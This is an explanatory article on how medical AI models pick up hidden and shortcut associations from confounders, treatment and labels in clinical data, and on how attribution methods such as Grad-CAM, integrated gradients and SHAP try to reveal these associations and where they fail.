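# Explaining the Hidden Associations That Medical AI Models Find in Clinical Data

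## How medical models learn associations that nobody pointed out to them

Medical AI models learn from the data of past patients to predict things about new ones, such as a diagnosis, a future illness or a laboratory value. Developers train them on X-rays and other scans, doctors' notes, blood tests and genetic sequences. Some of what the models learn is textbook medicine. They also learn hidden associations, which are statistical links between patient data and an outcome that no clinician pointed out to them. A clinician looking at the same scan often cannot find these links. A hidden association may be an early sign of disease, or it may come from a scanner setting or a treatment the patient had already received, and the prediction looks the same in each case.

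A current example is Percival, a University of Pennsylvania model that searches CT scans (stacks of X-ray cross-sections) for conditions the scans weren't ordered to detect. According to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), the team used roughly 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients. Percival found traces of chronic kidney disease and of atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat. It also flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than a comparison model, TotalSegmentator. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its data come from a single health system.

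An ordinary CT scan is a still image, so it cannot directly show atrial fibrillation, which is a disturbance of heart rhythm. A model that predicts the condition from a scan must rely on something else in the image. This could be an enlarged heart chamber, the wires of a pacemaker, or the worn bones of an old patient, since atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age. Getting a model to make the prediction is easier than finding out which of these it relies on, because of how training works.

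### From labelled patients to a prediction

Suppose a neural network is trained on chest X-rays, each labelled 1 if the patient had pneumonia and 0 if not. The network passes an image's pixel values through many layers of multiplications and additions to produce a single number *p* between 0 and 1. The multipliers, or weights, start out random, so at first *p* is meaningless. For each patient, a formula called the loss measures how far *p* is from the label *y*. A common choice is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is close to zero when *p* is near the correct label and grows steeply as *p* approaches the wrong one. The training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, *p* approximates the probability of the label given the image, P(Y|X). *Causality matters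 in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines the task in these terms.

Nobody specifies what pneumonia looks like. The loss depends only on the gap between the model's prediction *p* and the label *y*. A hazy patch in the lung helps reduce that gap, and so does a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray if that hospital treats more pneumonia than others. If the stamp predicts pneumonia as well as the haze does, the training procedure doesn't favour the haze.

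Developers check their models on patients held back from training. They usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress and a test set for the final score. Castro and colleagues warn that the test score becomes unrealistic when a team repeatedly consults the same test set while improving its model. A more basic problem is that a random split puts patients from the same hospitals and scanners in both the training and test sets, so the stamp works just as well in the test set as it did in training. A high test score makes it unlikely that the network merely memorised individual patients, but it doesn't rule out that the network relies on the stamp.

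### Scans, text and blood tests as numbers

A modality is one kind of data, and each modality has its own numerical form. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) represents an image as a block of H × W × C numbers (height, width and colour channels), a patient's laboratory values and vital signs as a list of *d* numbers, a genetic profile as a list of *g* numbers, one for each gene, and a clinical note as a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each of these then passes through its own encoder, a network that turns it into a vector (a list of perhaps several hundred numbers). Encoders for images are typically convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture, or transformers, which compare patches of the picture with one another. Encoders for text are language models. The numbers in the vector are not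 labelled, so there is generally no entry for "heart size" that a doctor could look up, which is a large part of why the associations stay hidden.

Combining the vectors is called fusion, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence in medicine*, sort the methods by when it happens:

| Fusion | What the model combines | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw or lightly processed data | Simple, keeps the original detail | Handles very different kinds of data badly |
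| Intermediate | The encoders' vectors | Can learn fine-grained links across modalities | Costly, needs well-paired data |
| Late | The finished predictions of separate models | Still works when a modality is missing | Only shallow interaction between modalities |

Intermediate fusion is the most interesting of these for hidden associations because it lets a model use a pattern that exists in neither modality alone, such as a normal-sized liver combined with a particular blood value. More generally, Nawaz and colleagues point out that the probability of a disease given all the modalities is not the product of its probabilities given each one, because the modalities depend on one another.

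A related method trains a network to represent images and text as vectors in one shared space. The network receives pairs of scans and reports and adjusts its weights so that a scan's vector lies near that of its own report and far from those of other patients' reports. *Merlin* (2024), which introduces a model of that name for abdominal CT, starts from this approach, partly because expert labels are expensive and the written report can take the place of a hand-made label. According to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*, the Merlin team linked scans from Stanford to radiology reports and diagnosis codes. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* gives the totals as more than six million CT images, nearly two million codes and over six million word fragments of report text. At that scale, no one can check by hand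 what each scan was paired with or why.

### What AUC measures

Most studies in this field report a score called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

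In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 86 medical tasks without training them for any of these. Performance varied widely by task. The best AUC was 0.90 for bleeding inside the skull on head CT, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) on CT. It was 1.00 for findings already written out in the text of a chest X-ray report.

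AUC measures only how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it, and it doesn't account for how rare the condition is. A model with an AUC of 0.90 might catch 8 of every 10 cases while wrongly flagging about 17 of every 100 healthy people. If that model screens for a cancer that 10 people in 10,000 have, it finds 8 of them and raises about 1,700 false alarms. This is a problem for any system that looks for disease in scans taken for other reasons. AUC also doesn't measure what the ranking is based on, so a model that relies on hospital stamps can still have a fairly high AUC.

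### Three questions inside one "why"

Suppose a model flags chronic kidney disease on CT scans, and investigators find that it gives higher scores to scans taken without contrast dye, the injected fluid that makes blood vessels stand out.

They now know what the model uses, which they could establish by experiment without knowing any medicine. But they could not learn why the missing dye predicts kidney disease in these data by inspecting the network. Doctors often withhold the dye from patients with weak kidneys, for fear of harming them further. The missing dye is therefore linked to the disease through a doctor who already knew the diagnosis. The model would be recognising known kidney patients, and would probably fail on the undiagnosed people that screening is for.

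If the network had relied on small, scarred kidneys, the last answer would have been very different, although the AUC might have been the same. Much confusion about explainable AI comes from mistaking an answer about what the model uses for an answer to the other two questions.

An association that a model learns can be an artefact, a proxy, a marker or a cause. The missing dye is an *artefact*, an association that arises from how people selected, imaged, recorded, treated or labelled the patients, and not from the disease. A *proxy* predicts the outcome only because it stands in for another variable. Eyeliner in a photograph of the eye can stand in for sex when a model estimates haemoglobin, and a BRAF mutation in a tumour can stand in for another tumour trait, microsatellite instability. Scarred kidneys are a *marker* because they reflect the disease or its biology without causing it. A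 *cause* is a factor that would change the outcome if somebody changed it. High blood pressure, for example, damages kidneys, and lowering it protects them. When a model relies on an artefact or a proxy instead of the sign it was meant to learn, researchers call this a *shortcut*. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcuts as correlations that come from confounders (variables that influence both the feature and the outcome) and not from the mechanism behind the outcome.

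A good model can use the effects of a disease as well as its causes. A good diagnostic sign is usually an effect. For example, a tumour causes the shadow on an X-ray, and that shadow is the best thing on the film to look at. To test the direction of causation, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that the image had been digitally edited and asking whether the label would have been different. Editing a photograph of a mole cannot change what the pathologist finds in the biopsy, so the disease causes the image and the model predicts the cause from its effect. Castro and colleagues call such tasks anticausal. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict on the same photograph ("benign", "suspicious"), editing the photograph could well change it. The image then causes the label, and the model learns to imitate the dermatologist.

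A feature can be useful for diagnosis even if it doesn't cause the disease. But there is a serious objection to a treatment aimed at such a feature, because removing a marker leaves the disease unchanged.

### How an association gets into the data

In the simplest route, which is the one developers hope for, the disease changes the body and those changes appear in the image. The disease also influences the label, so the image and label are associated because they share a cause. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Fair Lunch* that nobody observes the disease directly. The model trains on a stand-in, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a later outcome, which can be wrong. This route also lets models learn markers that clinicians have not yet noticed, which projects like Percival aim to find.

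A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome, and age is a very common one. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly in three datasets and learn age with an AUC of at least 0.90 in two of them. When the researchers trained a network to predict the patient's insurance, its heat maps highlighted bone edges and joints. Insurance has no anatomical signs of its own, so the network was probably estimating age. Age is visible in bones, and US Medicare mostly covers older people.

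Age also confounds comparisons between patients with different insurance. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) compared how well 117 models performed across insurance groups. People aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the Medicare radiographs, against 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, 59 of the models showed a significant difference in AUC between the insurance groups, but none did when the comparison was limited to patients in the same age band. The number of models with a significant difference in false positive rate, the share of people without a condition whom the model flags anyway, fell from 116 to 18. Some of that drop occurred because dividing patients by age made the groups smaller, and small groups differ more by chance. The median gap shrank only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected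 from chance alone rose from 0.020 to 0.054. Even so, after accounting for age and chance, there is little difference left for insurance to explain.

Selection works the other way round, with two arrows that end in the same place. Imagine that dermatologists take a biopsy either because a mole looks alarming or because the patient has a family history of melanoma. Both arrows point to "had a biopsy", and a biopsy dataset contains only people who had one. Within it, a patient with a harmless-looking mole probably got there through family history. Appearance and family history are therefore linked in the dataset, even if they are unrelated in the general population, and a model can learn that a harmless look is more worrying than it really is. Similarly, in the melanoma example in Castro and colleagues, patients have a biopsy only if the examination raised suspicion, so biopsy data misrepresent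 pigmented moles in general. Jones and colleagues add that access to care can affect who is in the dataset. If one racial group has more trouble getting to a dermatology clinic, the dataset's rate of disease for that group will be wrong, and a model that can detect race from the skin will learn the error.

Models can also learn associations from the equipment. The hospital is a confounder here because it influences both which scanner produces the image and which patients are seen, and so the label. Its effect on the image comes through the scanner, not the patient's body. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (2025) lists known cases, including the acquisition site in chest X-rays, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and the small letters that mark left and right on a film. Jones and colleagues describe a more troublesome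 variant, in which ultrasound clinics in different places receive patients at different stages of the same disease because their referral rules differ. Traces of the local machine then predict how advanced the disease will look, and a model that has learned this association cannot be transferred to a region with different rules. Jones and colleagues doubt that anything short of better data collection fixes the problem in general.

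Models can also learn from signs of care already given. A disease leads to a diagnosis and then to treatment, which can show up in the image. The standard example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube into the chest. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* recounts how Rueckel and colleagues examined two publicly available pneumothorax detectors and found that both were responding to the tube. Their performance differed substantially between patients with and without a tube, which matters because the patients without one are those who still need a diagnosis. The American College of Radiology gives a hypothetical example in which a pneumonia detector trained on hospital inpatients learns to recognize the equipment around the bed and then fails in outpatient clinics. Treatment can even reverse an association, as when pneumonia patients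 with asthma appear to be at low risk because hospitals treat them so aggressively.

This route is awkward because every causal link in it is real, including the one from the disease to the tube. An association can therefore result from the disease and still be worthless, because it appears only after somebody has made the diagnosis.

The last way a model can learn a hidden association is through its labels. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist may have read the patient's blood tests as well as the image before writing a report. A label taken from that report then depends partly on information that isn't in the image, but the model must still predict it from the image. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that extracts labels from reports and works better in English than in Spanish. Patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals get less accurate labels, and because those hospitals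 have their own scanners, an image classifier learns to associate the scanner with the errors. A patient's age can also affect the label. Doctors may give two patients with the same bone scan different diagnoses because one is older and osteoporosis is more likely at that age. Jones and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the hospitals that later use the model diagnose patients in the same way.

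They argue more broadly that these routes can leave identical statistical traces. They give six examples in pairs, with one harmless association in each pair and one that is not. It is impossible to distinguish the two from the data alone. For example, age predicts Alzheimer's disease in brain scans because age is a real risk factor, while race predicts skin cancer in a clinic's records because of who reached the clinic. Telling such cases apart requires knowing how people gathered the data, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

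### Knees, beans and beer

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained convolutional networks to predict from a knee X-ray alone whether a person avoided refried beans, and whether a person avoided beer. They chose these outcomes because they were absurd. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health that follows people with or at risk of worn knee joints at several clinical centres. The dataset contained over 25,000 X-rays, according to ZME Science, and Ocean State Media reported that the participants had also filled in surveys about their diet.

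The networks had some success, with an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. ZME Science and others reported these figures as accuracies of 63% and 73%, but accuracy is a different measure, which depends on how many participants avoid beans. Both AUCs are low by the standards of diagnostic AI, but still impressive given that nothing in a knee shows whether someone avoids beans or beer.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes the result to confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The team showed that networks could easily extract such information. According to ZME Science, the networks identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. They could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray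 machine and, Hill reports, even the year of the X-ray. Clues to the site include where technicians place the labels and which parts of the film they black out to hide a patient's name.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), describes the other half of the mechanism. It reports that a fairly small network learned to name the clinical centre behind a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and that the centres differed markedly in their patients' demographics and outcomes. Together, these findings mean that a network can predict an outcome partly by recognising the centre. In an invented example, two centres contribute 100 people each, and 30 people at the first and 60 at the second avoid beer. A network that recognises only the centre gives everyone at the second the higher score for avoiding beer. Its AUC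 is 0.65, slightly better than the real figure for beans, even though it has no information about anyone's knees.

Some of the signal may come from real anatomy rather than artefacts. Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, had already used 9,582 knee X-rays from the same collection to study whether networks could identify sex and race, noting that radiologists cannot reliably do either. Women and men differ in both their bones and how much beer they drink, so a network could infer sex from the shape of the joint and then use sex as a proxy for beer drinking. Showing that a model uses bone and ignores the labels on the film therefore does not establish that it has learned anything about the outcome.

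The study's most troubling result is that trying to remove the confounders helped only marginally. Hill said that an algorithm blocked from one source of information "will instead learn another it previously ignored". After a team corrects for site, sex and machine, for example, a model may still use the year the image was taken. Hill concludes that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when people use such models to discover new patterns in medicine. That seems right, especially for plausible findings, which people are more likely to believe than the one about beans.

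Models built for actual diagnosis behave similarly. *RoentMod* (2025) took chest X-rays without abnormal findings, used an image generator to add a single disease to each, and ran both versions through several diagnostic models. In every model, the added disease shifted the scores for all the other diseases tested. For example, adding oedema (fluid in the lungs) changed the prediction for hernia. The paper treats this as likely shortcut learning. Some of the effect may reflect a real pattern, because lung diseases do occur together in hospital patients, but a radiologist checking for a hernia would look for the hernia itself.

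## Scoring the inputs behind a single prediction

When fluid in the lungs shifts a model's score for hernia, a developer wants to know which part of the X-ray is responsible. The usual tool is attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. In a scan, the inputs are pixels, and software draws their scores as a heatmap over the image. In a patient's record, the inputs are laboratory values, diagnoses or words. Attribution methods are meant to show what a model uses, but people often also read the scores as evidence about the disease.

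### Gradients, baselines and heatmaps

The simplest score reuses the calculation behind training, but with the weights fixed. Software works out how the model's output *f* would change if each input, instead of each weight, rose slightly:

score of input j = ∂f/∂xⱼ

The calculation takes a trained model, one patient's image and the diagnosis in question, and produces one number per pixel. The resulting picture is called a saliency map. The map is exactly right for very small changes but can be badly wrong for larger ones. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a blood marker rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For a patient whose marker is at 2, the gradient is zero because a slight change doesn't affect the output, even though the marker is the only reason the output is 1.

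Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to argue for a method called integrated gradients. It compares the patient's input *x* with a neutral baseline *x′*, often a black image, and averages the gradient over the straight path between them:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the blood marker rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. The scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network.

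The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so the escaped air around a collapsed lung would score close to zero however much the model depends on it.

Grad-CAM, the usual source of the red-and-blue overlays in radiology papers, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map Aₖ a weight by averaging the gradient of the diagnosis score *y* over the map's Z cells. They then add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero:

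wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j))

For example, take two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which becomes 0, so evidence against the diagnosis disappears from the picture. The picture is also coarse, because the grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used has only 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth blob that a doctor sees comes from interpolation between the cells.

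Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes better than the plain gradient does. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, earlier gradient maps looked nearly the same for "cat" as for "dog", whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal. They also conceded that highlighting the cat doesn't explain why the network chose "tiger cat". Likewise, if a CT model predicts atrial fibrillation, highlighting the heart doesn't show whether the model relied on an enlarged chamber or a pacemaker's wires.

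### Shapley values for blood tests and records

Laboratory values and records have no picture to colour in, and researchers usually score them with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when input *j* joins, and average over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, write it as

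φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for high creatinine, 20 for high potassium, and 10 more when a patient has both. Creatinine adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Potassium adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values sum to the patient's 40 points. Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. For inputs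 of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

A record with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets *S*, so software such as the widely used SHAP package generally samples them or takes mathematical shortcuts. (Researchers can also treat a whole modality as a single input, which keeps the number of sets small.)

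The harder problem is what v(S) means. A model that expects five laboratory values can't run on three, so something has to stand in for the other two. One option is to fill them in with values from other patients, chosen without regard to the three known ones. This breaks the correlations among inputs. The other option is to fill them in with values that are typical of patients who share the three known ones, which keeps the correlations:

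broken: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

kept: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and clinical variables almost never are.

Waist size and body mass index (BMI) show how much this can change. Suppose a model's output is a patient's waist size, in standard deviations above average. The model doesn't use BMI, but BMI has a correlation of 0.8 with waist size. A patient is 2 standard deviations above average on both. If the scoring method breaks the correlation, waist size gets a score of 2 and BMI gets 0. If the method keeps the correlation, knowing only the BMI raises the expected output to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. BMI then adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.8, which is 40% of the total. Waist size gets the remaining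 1.2.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out BMI. The version of Shapley values that breaks correlations between inputs gave BMI no credit, while the version that keeps them gave BMI some of the credit that had gone to the other variables.

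Breaking the correlations means running the model on patients who could not exist, such as someone with a very large waist and the BMI of an underweight person, and a network's output for such patients may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues recommend breaking the correlations to explain a particular model, but keeping them to learn about biology. To test the second recommendation, they took gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by scores that keep the correlations recovered more of the 40 than scores that break them. With the correlations broken, switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the ranking.

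SHAP causes some confusion because its original definition keeps the correlations between inputs, while the approximation introduced with it breaks them. It is hard to interpret a chart that ranks BMI near the top without knowing which version was computed.

### A faithful score for an uninformative input

A score can describe the model perfectly and still mislead readers about the disease. Wilming and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-input example that translates easily to radiology. Suppose a model receives two brightness measurements from each scan, both expressed as deviations from the average scan. Lesion brightness is x₁ = z + d, where *z* is the disease signal and *d* is the extra brightness that the scanner adds to the whole image. Background brightness is x₂ = d. Because *d* is independent of the disease, background brightness alone predicts disease no better than guessing.

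The best model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the scanner's effect and leaves *z*. For a patient with z = 2 and d = 3, lesion brightness is 5, background brightness is 3, and the model correctly outputs 2. The table gives the scores, assuming that *z* and *d* follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Method | Lesion brightness (x₁ = 5) | Background brightness (x₂ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
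| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley value, correlations broken | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley value, correlations kept | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Background brightness gets a score of −3. This score accurately reflects the model, which subtracts the background and would have output 5 instead of 2 if the background had been average. But background brightness is not a sign of disease, so a doctor would be wrong to read the score as strong evidence against disease, though that is the natural reading.

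Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input. Looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can outrank the informative input. Wilming and colleagues construct cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large. Keeping the correlations shrinks x₂'s score in this example but doesn't remove it.

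*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen with ordinary clinical data. Imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is unusual, and age gets a substantial score. A hospital checking the model for age bias might conclude that it treats old age as a risk, when it is actually correcting for age. Similarly, a developer who sees −3 on the background might suspect a scanner shortcut and remove that input. The model would then have only x₁, and the scanner would contaminate every prediction.

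Covariance, in the last row of the table, is a partial remedy. It measures whether an input and the model's output rise and fall together across many patients, and it is zero for the background. Calculating it requires patient data as well as the model, and the result describes the patients as a group, not any one of them. Wilming and colleagues established this for a linear model, and the right answer is less clear when inputs interact, as they do in most neural networks. Still, it is easy to check whether a high-scoring input has any relationship with the diagnosis, and there is little reason to skip that check.

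### Testing the maps

A test of whether scores are faithful is hard to design. When a map looks wrong, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the way the test altered the image, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished between these.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimum requirement that a saliency map should change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random ones. The test randomizes the weights all at once, layer by layer from the output down, or in a single layer, and compares the maps before and after. A fully randomized network has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

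Some popular methods did poorly. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, still produced the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input still produced a recognisable handwritten 3 from a network trained on random labels. The multiplication helps explain this because it makes the input image visible in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out that multiplication, and methods that don't modify the gradients then responded strongly to randomisation. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

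The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified version, both passed. So the test can rule out a map that doesn't depend on the model, but passing it is weak evidence that the map is right.

A more demanding test deletes the highest-scoring parts of an image first and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied it to seven attribution methods and a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They scored each method by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they painted the deleted patches black, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358,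 about the same as deleting patches at random (0.355). When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, random deletion scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with the transformer's attention both scored 0.336.

The likely reason is that black squares produce an image unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence drops sharply wherever they are placed. The second result is more believable, and it favors Grad-CAM. But the model was right only 57% of the time on 116 test scans, and the study covers a single task. Judging maps by eye can also mislead. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, every method designed to explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, although the methods differed considerably in the deletion test.

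The oldest way to grade a heatmap is to compare it with outlines drawn by people. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the hottest areas of their heatmaps for ordinary photographs. They got the label or the box wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% when they used plain gradients. Radiologists' outlines of disease allow the same comparison on X-rays. However, the test works only if the model relies on signs of the disease. If a pneumonia model relies on a hospital stamp instead, a heatmap that correctly highlights the stamp will fail the test.

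Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, therefore combined outlines with an experiment on the model. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, focusing on three versions of the medical model MedGemma. Many such systems display "attention", the weight that the network gives to each image patch, as an explanation. On 637 chest X-rays, the base model's attention overlapped less with the radiologist's box (0.037) than with a box placed at random elsewhere (0.052). The researchers also covered each of 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded how the answer shifted. The correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was −0.098, and +0.061 on another dataset, which suggests that the two were almost unrelated.

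One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was very little image use for a heatmap to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast this with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. The contrast is smaller than this suggests. For one of the classifiers, the hottest point fell inside the radiologist's outline in only 37.5% of cases, and about a fifth of the total heat fell inside it. For the best vision-language maps, the figures were 51% and about a fifth. The covering experiment is more convincing evidence against attention maps because it doesn't depend on where a radiologist would look.

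### What no score can guarantee

Some of the failures have a mathematical cause that better engineering will not remove. Suppose someone wants to know how a model behaves near one patient, for example whether its output would rise if potassium rose slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, scores from SHAP or integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete and that treats inputs separately when the model simply adds up their effects.

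The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input, such as potassium. Completeness requires that input's score to equal the model's output for this patient minus the average output over the baseline patients. Changing the model's curve far from this patient's potassium level can change that average without changing the curve nearby. The same score is therefore compatible with a curve that rises, falls or stays flat at the patient's level. A score of zero is just as ambiguous. Even in a linear model, a patient with exactly average potassium gets a score of zero for potassium, however heavily the model weights it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival results, an inference that doesn't hold in general.

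A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was roughly at chance. The researchers propose changing the input in question and running the model again instead. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs, a lot of computation for such a small question, would be guaranteed to detect over 90% of the cases in which the watermark matters, with no false alarms.

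*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a second theorem, with a proof checked by computer in the language Lean. It shows that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that every pair of inputs is put in order. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when kidneys fail. One training run may produce a model that relies on creatinine, and another an equally accurate model that relies on urea. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, and one that stays the same has to leave the two tests tied. Researchers should therefore retrain the model a few times and see whether the order of two correlated blood tests holds before treating it as a biological discovery.

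### Visible marks and invisible patterns

Heatmaps work best when a shortcut is small, stays in one place and is easy to recognize. If a model relies on the letter that marks the left side of an X-ray, the heatmap shows a hot spot in the corner of the film, and readers don't need medical theory to see that something is wrong. Heatmaps can expose reliance on chest tubes and hospital stamps in the same way.

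Attribution maps can mislead when a model relies on a property of the whole image, such as overall brightness. If a model's output is the average brightness of all the pixels, the gradient is the same everywhere and the saliency map is a uniform grey. Integrated gradients with a black baseline scores each pixel in proportion to its brightness, so the map is a copy of the X-ray, with the bones brightest. A viewer would probably conclude that the model relies on the bones. Texture causes a similar problem, because a fine grain that the scanner leaves across the whole image has no specific location to highlight. Even when a map highlights the right structure, it can't show whether the structure's shape, density or edge matters.

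OSCAR compares heatmaps numerically to try to find shortcuts that people can't see. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) start from a suspicion, for example that a model uses a patient's sex to predict fluid around the lungs. They train two more networks, one to predict the same diagnosis from data in which men and women have it equally often, and one to predict sex. For each test image and each network, they compute a heatmap, divide it into regions and rank the regions by average heat. Each network's profile is the median rank of each region across all images.

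If the suspect model uses sex, its profile should resemble the sex predictor's. Some resemblance is innocent, though, since all three networks look at chests. Achara and colleagues therefore subtract from both profiles whatever the balanced network's profile predicts, and correlate what remains:

ρ = corr(suspect − prediction from balanced, sex − prediction from balanced)

The researchers tested this on models with a planted shortcut. Of 10,000 training X-rays, 4,975 came from women with fluid and 4,975 from men without it. Only 25 came from women without fluid and 25 from men with it. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. In a brain MRI experiment with Alzheimer's disease and sex, it was 0.89. As the researchers added more exceptions to the X-ray training data, up to 40% of the total, the correlation fell towards zero.

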